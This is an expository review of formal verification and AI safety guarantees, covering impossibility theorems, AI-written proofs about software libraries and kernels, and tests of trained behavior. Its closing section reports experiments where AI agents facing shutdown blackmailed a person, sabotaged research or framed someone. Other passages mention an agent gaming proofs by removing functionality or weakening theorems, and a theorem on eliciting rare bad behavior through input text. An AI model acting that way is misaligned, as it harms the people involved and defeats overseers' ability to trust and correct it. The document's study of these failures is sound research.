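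A robot can also obey every rule and still fail its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes "safe dead ends", where the next movement is harmless but the robot's own later choices will never complete the task safely. The paper's exact solution, the robot version of h, weights each movement by the chance that the robot will go on to finish safely. It is as impractical to compute as h, so the paper also gives an approximation that compares a few alternative movements only when a warning triggers.

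Across six simulated settings, the new method lowered the total safety cost, a running count of unsafe events, by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. In one episode, the unmodified robot failed to reach an apple and had a safety cost of 23. A method that checked only the next movement had the lowest safety cost, 3, but it stopped early and also failed to reach the apple. The new method reached the apple with a safety cost of 11. It offers no guarantee, because it does not reconsider a movement if the warning fails to trigger at a dead end.

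### Structured output in products

Reddy and colleagues note that constrained decoding is already common in commercial services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both call the feature "structured outputs". A developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields a reply must contain and the type of each. The technique lets the provider promise that every finished reply will match the schema, but not that the values will be right or that a reply will finish before it reaches the token limit.

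That promise is still useful when another program reads the reply, since one missing brace can stop the program. It also has some value for safety. If an AI agent can send email only by filling in a record, and the schema lists three permitted recipients, then no finished record can include a fourth. The schema does not restrict what the email says.

The alternative is to train a model to follow formats and then ask for the one you want. Banerjee and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can't guarantee the format, but Reddy and colleagues found that this approach can work very well. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model, already trained to follow instructions, for answers to grade-school math problems in JSON. Without blocking, 91.1% of its replies were both correct and in the right format, compared with 86.4% with blocking. When they asked the same model for formal logic, the figures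 were 0% without blocking and 18.7% with it. JSON is common in training data and the logic notation is rare, which probably explains the difference. Drafting first and then blocking gave the best result on both tasks, 95.2% for math and 25.6% for logic.

A simpler way to guarantee the format of a trained model's replies is to have a program check each finished reply, discard it if it's illegal, and ask again. This doesn't bias the choice among legal replies. In the five-bit example, it gives each legal string its correct probability of 1/17 and needs fewer than two attempts on average. A model that gets the format right 90% of the time needs about 1.1 attempts. If only one reply in a million is legal, retrying takes far too many attempts, and blocking is the practical choice. Retrying also works only if nothing acts on the reply before the check, since a robot that has already driven into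 the bedroom can't undo the movement.

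## Do impossibility theorems rule out general guarantees?

Although a parser can always check whether a finished reply obeys a grammar, no program can determine how every other program will behave. This result goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work, and several recent papers use it to argue that nobody can guarantee that an AI system is safe. The underlying theorems are correct, but whether they support that conclusion depends on which systems and properties they cover.

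### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. Someone could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code, loops forever if H answers that P will stop, and stops if H answers that it won't. H would be wrong about P, so H can't exist.

The same problem arises for safety questions. For any program P and input w, we can write a controller for the 10-liter water tank that adds no water while it runs P on w in the background. If P stops, the controller opens the valve and floods the tank. This controller is safe exactly when P runs forever on w, so a verifier that correctly classified every possible controller would solve the halting problem.

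Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves the theorem in a few lines with much the same construction. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length.

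Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume there is a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects each output, and show that no verifier can decide for an arbitrary AI whether the judge would accept all of the AI's outputs.

But they draw a constructive conclusion, because the impossibility result is about arbitrary systems. If designers start with parts they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, everything they build is safe. In the simplest design, the judge checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one it is known to accept. Like a shield, this works without any analysis of the model, as long as the model always halts. The replacements may make the system less accurate, and someone still has to write the judge.

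Turing's argument also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. The question is decidable for a finite system, but the number of cases to check is astronomical, as it is in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from finite states.

### How hard the restricted cases are

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

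A logic puzzle shows why. Let x and y each be true (1) or false (0), and require that at least one is true and at least one is false. A network can take any x and y between 0 and 1 and compute

min(1, x + y) + min(1, 2 − x − y) − min(x, 1 − x) − min(y, 1 − y)

Each "min" needs only one ReLU. The first two terms each reach 1 when the two conditions hold, and the last two subtract a positive amount unless x and y are each exactly 0 or 1. The output is 2 at the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1 when x and y are both ½.

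The same recipe turns a puzzle with m conditions into a network whose output reaches m exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could always tell whether the output stays below m could therefore tell whether each such puzzle has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

Transformers can be much harder to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified kind in which each attention step copies information from one position instead of blending several. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can always decide it in less than doubly exponential time. If "accepting" a text means doing something forbidden, this is the very basic safety question of whether any text can make the transformer do it.

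The difficulty arises because a small transformer can reject every input except extremely long ones. Suppose it accepts only texts made of blocks numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, in order. Attention lets it compare each block with the previous one to check that the number has gone up by one. An accepted text then needs 16 blocks, and each extra bit doubles the number of blocks while making the transformer only slightly larger.

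If the numbering repeats, the transformer can also compare each block with the previous block that had the same number. This is enough to check every step of another computer's calculation. Bergsträßer and colleagues use it to build transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols, which is about 10^77 for n = 8.

Nobody can send a chatbot a text that long. If we ask only about texts of up to L tokens, the problem is in NP, because we can check a suspected bad text by running the transformer on it. The problem is still hard, but no harder than the ReLU problem. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters, since these might be easier to verify.

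### Sound, complete and fast

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) combines results like these into a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable (able to run in polynomial time) at once. A sound and complete verifier always gives the right answer, so if it were also tractable, it would solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, which most researchers believe is impossible. For systems as powerful as arbitrary programs, even a slow verifier can't be both sound and complete.

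Any two of the three are possible together. Developers who give up tractability can use exact solvers, which are practical for components of moderate size, such as embedded controllers. If they give up soundness instead, they are left with tests and scores, among which Agarwal includes red-teaming, benchmarks and reward models.

Giving up completeness means rejecting some safe systems, which reduces expressive power. For programs, this loss is provable. Suppose every program in a language halts, as in the restricted language for Netflix's game scripts. We can list the programs that turn one whole number into another as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We can then define a program D that takes a number n, runs Pₙ on n, and adds 1.

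D always halts because each Pₙ does. But D gives a different answer from P₁ on input 1, from P₂ on input 2, and so on, so no program in the language computes the same function as D. The programs that a sound halting verifier approves form a list of the same kind. So for any such verifier, there are functions that some always-halting program computes but no approved program does.

The theorem doesn't establish how much losing those functions matters in practice. D is a contrived program that game designers don't need. Certified training makes image classifiers much less accurate, but researchers measured that loss in experiments, and it doesn't follow from any impossibility theorem.

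Agarwal also suggests limiting the inputs to a bounded region to make verification both sound and tractable. This isn't enough by itself, because the puzzle networks above accept only inputs between 0 and 1 and are still hard to verify. Agarwal's argument covers networks of a fixed size, for which any finite computation technically counts as polynomial.

The paper's experiment is also weak evidence for the trilemma, because it shows only that interval bounds are loose, which was already well known. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds could certify at most 49% of that region, which Agarwal presents as confirmation of the trilemma. But an exact verifier could check the whole region in moments, because 32 ReLUs divide a plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each piece.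 The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so the property may fail in places.

A second barrier in the paper applies to sound verifiers that learn about a system only by querying it. With n queries, such a verifier fails to certify safe systems at a rate of at least 1/(2(n + 1)) in the worst case, or one in 2,000 for 999 queries. This is a limit on black-box testing rather than on proof, because the system's behavior in Agarwal's example depends on a single threshold, and a verifier that could read the threshold would settle the question immediately.

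### What regulators can still ask for

The theorems are a good reason for regulators not to wait for a tool that takes any AI model and reports whether it is safe. No such tool can work for arbitrary programs, and one for large networks would sometimes take far too long to run.

A regulator could instead require developers to supply a proof with each system, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The theorems don't rule this out, because the developer chooses the design and can avoid the hard cases. Rice's theorem applies to operating systems too, but engineers still proved that seL4 meets its specification. A proof requirement would exclude some safe systems. The main policy question is whether it would exclude the useful ones, and regulators can't use complexity theory to determine that.

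In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) defends a stronger reading, arguing that highly capable AI systems search for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. Worst-case results would therefore matter for these systems, even though they matter little for many problems because typical cases are easy.

Yao's argument mixes up two kinds of worst case. An AI that searches for edge cases is looking for bad inputs or situations, and a worst-case proof covers every one that its specification includes. The complexity theorems are about the networks that are hardest to verify, and an AI's search for edge cases doesn't make its own network harder to verify. The argument would apply if someone, or the AI itself, designed a network to resist analysis. A sound verifier would then return "unknown", and a regulator who required proof would keep the system off the market.

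### Guarantees in open-ended use

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use. The paper cites the results on ReLU networks and transformers, as well as Agarwal's. It also describes work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

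Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and that worst-case theorems don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. These concessions allow for most of what advocates of narrow proofs want to do.

The remaining claim is about general-purpose systems in a changing world, and Großmann's examples support it better than the theorems do. In one, an AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction. Given what anyone knows at the time, this is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a very similar interaction, and the same help becomes dangerous. No verifier could have caught this, because the specification would have needed a fact that didn't exist yet.

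In another example, a model that isn't allowed to attack software has to build a secure chat application. It finds a previously unknown flaw in a popular cryptographic library and avoids the affected function with an odd workaround. The model has followed its rule, but a careful reader may be able to infer from the workaround where the flaw is.

Both examples concern the specification gap, which also affects trained behavior. They would be just as troubling if every verification problem could be solved quickly. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring and more resilient institutions, for reasons similar to those behind ARIA's change of course.

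Großmann also objects, as others have, that the guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* are only as good as the specification and the world model.

### Where the stronger claims go wrong

Some papers claim much more than Großmann does. Yao says five independent proofs show that safe, highly capable AI is impossible, but at least two of the proofs don't support that conclusion.

The first is about verification. Yao proves that checking a system with m-bit inputs is hard when the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m, and says that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. For m of 30 or more, 2^−m is already less than one in a billion, so the hardness proof doesn't cover that tolerance. For m of 29 or less, there are at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could try them all. The theorem therefore doesn't make Yao's own safety target impractical to check at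 any input size.

The second is a claim that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that they take up no volume among the possible settings of a network's weights. Yao defines a safety margin, calls a network safe if its margin is at least ε, and assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. But then if a network's margin is above ε, all networks with sufficiently similar weights are safe too, and together they take up some volume. Consistent with this, 186 of the 50,000 random policies in Yao's own simulation (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Safe policies were rare in that random sample, but developers don't choose weights at random.

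Gumbau Mezquita considers AI systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. The proof assumes the system can make any computable change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes. The paper also describes a system that stops after each change until a verifier has checked the new version. This is slow and may block useful improvements, but it removes the need to predict whether the property will hold.

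Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems is that any bounded verification scheme that doesn't reject correct evidence can be fooled at every stage of a system's evolution. By definition, these schemes check only a system's behavior on finitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita thinks every verifier has this limit, because no algorithm can finish inspecting infinitely many inputs, but a proof can cover them all without inspecting each one. If a program returns x + x for any whole number x, one line of algebra shows that the result is always even. The theorem does show a limit of testing, which if anything strengthens the case for proof.

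*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) claims to prove that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general systems. Undecidability alone can't establish this. For example, a controller that never adds water to a tank will never flood it, even though no algorithm can decide for every controller whether it will cause a flood.

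They propose relying on groups of AI agents that disagree, and tested this in ten ethical debates with 1,029 comments. Open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones, which they interpret as a source of resilience. But the experiment measured changes of opinion, which are weak evidence that such groups would prevent harm.

### How understanding shortens a proof

The hardness results rely on networks that someone could build to be hard to verify. A trained network may work in a fairly simple way, and someone who understands how it works can avoid checking most of the cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers to report the largest of a few numbers, and tried 102 strategies for proving that the models were accurate.

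Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on all of them and gives its exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism, in which attention concentrates on the largest number and the rest of the network copies whatever attention has selected. This proof can group inputs by a few features, such as the largest, second-largest and last numbers, and check only the worst case in each group, which leaves on the order of 64³, or about 262,000, cases.

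Even shorter proofs replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations and bounded the error. These proofs generally gave looser bounds, so the provable accuracy fell further below the real accuracy. But proofs that more faithfully reflected what the model did gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was the part of each network that nobody could explain. Suppose an approximation leaves 100 small errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are unrelated, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 1. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. In a network with many layers, these worst-case errors compound until the bound is useless.

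In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to a harder component, the ReLU layer, in networks that add numbers as on a clock face. They found that each neuron in the layer acts like a thin rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. This let them bound the whole layer without running it on every pair of numbers. Both studies used one-layer transformers, which are tiny compared with commercial language models.

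### Estimates in place of proof

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, would stop requiring proof for the unexplained part. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes estimates that treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. For the 100 errors, this gives a typical total of about 1 instead of a limit of 10. If someone later noticed that the errors tended to have the same sign, the estimate would change. These estimates aren't guarantees, because a correct proof never needs such revision.

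They could still be very useful if they revealed failures too rare for testing to find. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a limited version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, where they tried to estimate how often small transformers would produce a particular token when the rate was too low to measure by random sampling.

One group of methods fitted a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity and calculated the rate from that. The other group, called importance sampling, drew inputs that were more likely to produce the token, then corrected for that bias. Both did better than ordinary sampling. The first group is closest to the center's approach, but importance sampling, a cleverer form of testing, did better, at least on these small models. Presuming independence is also riskiest when an attacker is involved, because the attacker will look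 for inputs that make the errors occur together.

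## What changes when AI systems write the proofs?

Undecidability doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The practical obstacle has been labor, because verifying even a small operating-system kernel took specialists many years. During 2026, AI models took over much of the proof writing in several large projects. Dickson expected this to leave the harder work of modeling and specification, and there is now enough evidence to check that prediction.

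### An untrusted prover and a trusted checker

Rocq and Lean are proof assistants, programs in which people or machines write formal proofs. Each has a small checker that accepts a proof, whoever wrote it, only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 wastes money, but it can't get a false theorem past a correct checker.

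Here is a short program to prove something about. It holds a file of n bytes in memory and hands it out in pieces. The variable pos, which starts at 0, records how many bytes it has handed out so far. When another program asks for len bytes, it does the following:

1. Set k = min(len, n − pos).
2. Copy k bytes, starting at position pos.
3. Set pos = pos + k.

The specification is that the program never copies anything from beyond the end of the file. This gives a proof obligation, the statement that someone has to prove:

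if 0 ≤ pos ≤ n and len ≥ 0, then k ≥ 0 and pos + k ≤ n

The smaller of two numbers is at most each of them, so k ≤ n − pos. Adding pos to both sides gives pos + k ≤ n. Since len and n − pos are both at least 0, so is k. After step 3, pos is again between 0 and n, so the same argument works for the next request and for every later one. (The tank's shield works the same way, with liters in place of bytes.)

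A model might instead produce a proof that infers pos + k ≤ n from k ≤ len. The checker would reject it because that doesn't follow. A proof about compiled code also has to deal with numbers that wrap around when they get too large, the file's exact location in memory, and every instruction the processor runs. This work is tedious, and AI systems have an obvious advantage at it because they don't get tired.

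### Turning tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem used this division of labor in their proofs about 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Each library already had a fuzz harness, a small program that passes these inputs to the library's functions.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that compiles the library and its harness into a single program for a RISC-V processor. The program includes standard checks that make it crash immediately on an invalid memory access, because otherwise it might read the wrong memory and carry on. Software then combines the program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Nobody writes any part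 of this theorem by hand. Claude searches for a proof, and Rocq checks it.

When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves it. The proof therefore applies only to the patched version.

This creates an incentive to remove functionality, since the easiest way to make a program that never crashes is to make one that does nothing. The team therefore penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. These incentives and inspections are sensible, but they don't prove that the patched program still does its job.

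According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the whole project produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. Few people will ever read these proofs or need to.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in the library libexpat that is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities. Others appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, which random testing is unlikely to produce. These libraries had already been through automated testing, so the bugs are good evidence for Tegmark and Omohundro's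 argument that tests miss failures that a proof attempt would expose.

A few of the results cover more than crashes. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it, and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. Proving that such a harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original data. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib conforms to its published standard.

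The proofs cover programs that run one thread at a time, on RISC-V, with all their library code built in. Most people use these libraries on other processors and load shared code when the program starts, as Anthropic acknowledges. The 64-megabyte limit is less fundamental because the team can raise it by regenerating the theorem and redoing the proof. Lim and colleagues write that the token cost of writing proofs, among other things, must come down before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing. Reusing one proof for code that many libraries share would help reduce that cost.

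### From person-years to months

Lim and colleagues put the effort of verifying the seL4 kernel at roughly twenty person-years, while other counts go as high as 27. People wrote 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C, a ratio of 23 to 1 (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). For CompCert, a verified compiler, the ratio was 8 to 1 (Dafny, *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*, 2025).

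The closest machine-assisted comparison is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel used in teaching at MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its 6,657 lines of code in 102 days with Claude Code writing proofs. Even if both worked on it full time, that is a little over half a person-year, including building the framework from scratch. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. That is ten times the ratio for seL4, partly because this proof covers the compiled bytes and several processor cores running at once.

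Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind. The researchers fixed 11 bugs, made a few other small changes, and verified the rest of the code unchanged. Designing software for verification, which advocates of proof have often said is required, now looks less necessary for programs of this size.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich didn't have to read the proofs, but they still laid out the overall plan in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications. Their prompts total about three times the length of their paper.

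Their main theorem is strong but has clear limits. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted error messages. To prove this, they had to show that the kernel handles memory, interrupts, the disk and power failures correctly. But a machine that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. They checked that the real system does print by running it, which is an adequate test. The theorem also doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another. seL4's developers have proved this for their kernel, except for leaks through timing.

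The project also found a bug in the formal model of RISC-V processors, which the proof has to assume is correct. Attempting the proof exposed the error in this case, but there is no reason to expect that it always will.

The x86 processors in most servers and many personal computers are harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what may be the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The project began in mid-September 2026, and the proof came out on October 30.

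The routine that compares two pieces of text shows the difference in difficulty. In the simpler C library in Anthropic's work, it has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The version that glibc selects for the processor in the x86 study has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and every program runs it before its own code starts.

The x86 result is much narrower than the one for the 123 libraries. It covers a few programs, again with one thread and all library code built in, and assumes the exact processor model of the developers' test machine. The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way, but the program may still crash during startup. For now, the result mainly shows that the method can also work on a widely used processor.

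### A correct proof about the wrong program

One small mistake can make the file reader from earlier unsafe. Suppose the programmer writes k = min(len, n) instead of k = min(len, n − pos). On the first request pos is 0, so the two formulas agree.

Lim and colleagues built this example to show how a fuzz harness can be a faulty specification. Their harness opens a file, makes one request for up to 64 bytes, and closes it. The theorem that this harness never crashes is true, and a prover can establish it for every file under 64 megabytes. But suppose another program reads a 64-byte file 40 bytes at a time. On the second request, pos is 40 and k is min(40, 64) = 40, so the reader copies up to position 80, 16 bytes past the end.

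The function is meant for reading in pieces. The obligation pos + k ≤ n fails here because 80 is greater than 64, but the prover only had to show it for pos = 0.

The example shows that the label "verified" can hide such bugs, but it is constructed, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries have them. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field but still complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A company that picks a library because of the label would need to know which sequence of calls the theorem covers, and I doubt many would check.

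Lim and colleagues propose a better harness, which can turn its input into any sequence of calls that a well-behaved program could make. It has to leave out illegal calls, such as reading from a file after closing it, because a crash there is the caller's fault. In their workflow, AI agents infer which calls are legal from the code and documentation and write the ordering rules in temporal logic, and people then check the result. But an agent that infers the rules from buggy code might rule out the calls that trigger the bug.

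They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder, since they have to cover call sequences of any length.

### When models write the specification

If models can write proofs, it's natural to ask them to write the specifications too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in Clever, a benchmark of programming tasks, but the benchmark's own check accepted 81.3%. It can therefore be hard to settle whether a specification is right, even on a benchmark.

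Tolmach and Klaus collect less encouraging results. When one agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean, Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another study, models' formal descriptions of real distributed systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. Claude's description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement passed every check, but it essentially reproduced the specification from a well-known paper on the general method and had little to do with Etcd.

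An example from Cornish and colleagues, which Tolmach and Klaus quote, shows how translating a mistake into Lean can hide it. The researchers gave a model a deliberately false step, which said that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

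An error in an intermediate specification tends to make the proof of the final theorem fail, which exposes the error. Something like this happened in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026). AI agents noticed that one of the researchers' specifications allowed behavior that the overall theorem ruled out, gave examples, and proposed the correct fix. But if the final theorem itself is too weak, the proof still succeeds, and an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the theorem.

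People can partly remedy these problems by checking that at least one real case satisfies a theorem's assumptions, which would have caught the 3^x example. They can also run a formal model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results, as Tolmach and Klaus suggest. And they can read the specification, which is usually far shorter than the proof. In the processor project, people reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions after an agent finished its task.

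The same arrangement worked for parts of liblzma, a widely used compression library. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) kept control of the models and specifications while agents built the proofs over 1,595 sessions. The 22 resulting theorems cover memory safety and some functional correctness, and the work exposed a case of undefined behavior.

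Liblzma also shows what such theorems leave out. In 2024, a backdoor was found in the library's build process, which a proof about the source code doesn't cover. A proof about the compiled program would at least apply to the altered version, but a theorem that the program never crashes could still hold if the backdoor runs without crashing.

The proofs hold up well within their limits. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a Lean-verified program that went through 105 million test runs with heavy use of Claude. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find two bugs, both in parts the proofs didn't cover, including one in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

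### Proofs about software and proofs about models

Claude wrote many of these proofs, but the theorems are about parsers, kernels and a processor, not AI models. A language model runs on ordinary software that multiplies numbers and picks tokens, and someone could try to prove that this software never crashes. Such a proof could hold for any model weights, in which case it would apply equally to a helpful model and to one trained to deceive people.

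Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross co-wrote Anthropic's study of 123 libraries and also worked on the compact proofs about transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. The libraries are in everyday use, while the transformers had only one layer. A programmer who writes a parser usually has reasons to think it stays within bounds, and a proof can make those reasons precise. For most of a large network, nobody knows any such reasons, and for a quality like honesty, nobody has a theorem to prove. Easier proof search might help find the missing reasons, but it doesn't help anyone state a theorem about honesty.

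People who want proof before deployment can fairly claim that one part of their plan now works. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes how ten agents built a version of zlib and proved it correct in Lean, which is close to the proof-carrying code that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted from untrusted AI. The objection that proofs take too much labor is much weaker for software than it was a year ago. But the zlib proof isn't evidence that anyone can write an accurate world model or define harm for a DNA synthesizer.

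Advocates of training and testing can reply that everything Claude proved was already easy to state. Nobody has proved anything comparable about open-ended conversation, which is where they said proof would fail. They can also point out that the team had to use penalties and audits for Claude's patches to manage its behavior wherever no theorem constrained it. But they can no longer say that formal verification is too expensive for ordinary software without checking the latest figures.

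The middle position gains the most. A gateway in front of a water company's controls, or a runtime that limits what an AI agent may do, is ordinary software, and the kernel and library results suggest that proofs about such components are becoming practical. ARIA is already funding tools to write them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes a longer-term goal of AI that people can trust in areas that now need human oversight at every step. That trust would depend heavily on the specifications.

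## Does trained behavior hold in new situations?

Nobody has formulated a theorem to prove about honesty or good judgment, so researchers mostly have to test experimentally whether trained behavior carries over out of distribution, to situations unlike those in the training data. There is one relevant theorem, but its result isn't encouraging.

### A theorem about rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that if training makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, some input can make it likely again. The proof depends on a particular picture of how a language model works, in which the model is a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

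P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P is the probability that the whole model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad part and the good part, and α is the bad part's weight before the model has read anything. Reading a text changes the weights, just as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses:

odds of the bad part after a text = [α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(text)/P₊(text)]

If α is one in a million, a text that is a million times as likely under the bad part makes the odds about even. Four assumptions ensure that suitable texts exist:

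- α is greater than 0.
- The bad part behaves badly whatever it reads. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average score never rises above some negative number γ.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. After any amount of text from the bad part, their predictions for the next sentence still differ, on average, by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than β.
- The model's weights are fixed, and nothing else intervenes while it writes.

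For any ε above 0, an input of about this many sentences can then bring the model's average score below γ + ε:

(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, making the behavior a million times rarer adds just 13.8/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at about 20 for one behavior of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, and the model did start to behave badly after a few sentences. They could not extract the model's actual bad component, so they substituted a copy trained to behave badly.

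Fine-tuning may partly offset its own benefit by raising β. The estimate of β was about five times smaller for a model without fine-tuning. Suppose, with invented weights, that fine-tuning cuts α from one in ten to one in ten million but raises β from 4 to 20. With ε at 0.01, the length in the formula falls from about 2.1 sentences to 1.1, even though the behavior is a million times rarer. Wolf and colleagues offer this effect only as a conjecture and tested just two behaviors.

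The theorem would not apply if the behavior were removed completely, because α would be 0. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do this, since even its exact solution leaves every previously possible answer possible. Limiting input length also avoids the theorem's conditions, but it doesn't prove safety, because the formula gives a length sufficient to trigger the behavior, and a shorter text might also trigger it. The theorem still applies if the model generates n answers and keeps the best one, which adds about a third of a sentence to the required length when n is 1,000 and β is 20. Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model while it writes, such as adjusting its internal vectors. The theorem also would not apply to a system in which a separate program replaces bad answers with safe ones.

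The easiest assumption to doubt is that the two parts stay distinguishable. A well-trained model might learn to expect hostile text from users and still answer well. Such text would be about equally likely under both parts, so it would barely change the odds. Nobody has shown that real models work this way or that they satisfy the assumption.

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the worst input someone could find. It doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave when nobody is trying to make it misbehave.

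### Training on cases like the test

Kutasov and colleagues studied misbehavior of that kind. Anthropic had placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known test, an agent reading a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed that person. Across this test and two others, which involved sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time.

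The researchers think the model behaves this way because, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, it falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers don't think training accidentally rewarded the behavior.

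Researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on dilemmas similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and trained on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation to misbehave. Misbehavior fell from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small drop for examples so close to the test.

They then changed the reasoning in the examples. When generating responses, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to act openly and leave important decisions to people, and they deleted these instructions before training. The model still resisted the temptation in every example, but it now more often explained its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the opportunity. Training on the best version of these examples reduced misbehavior to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

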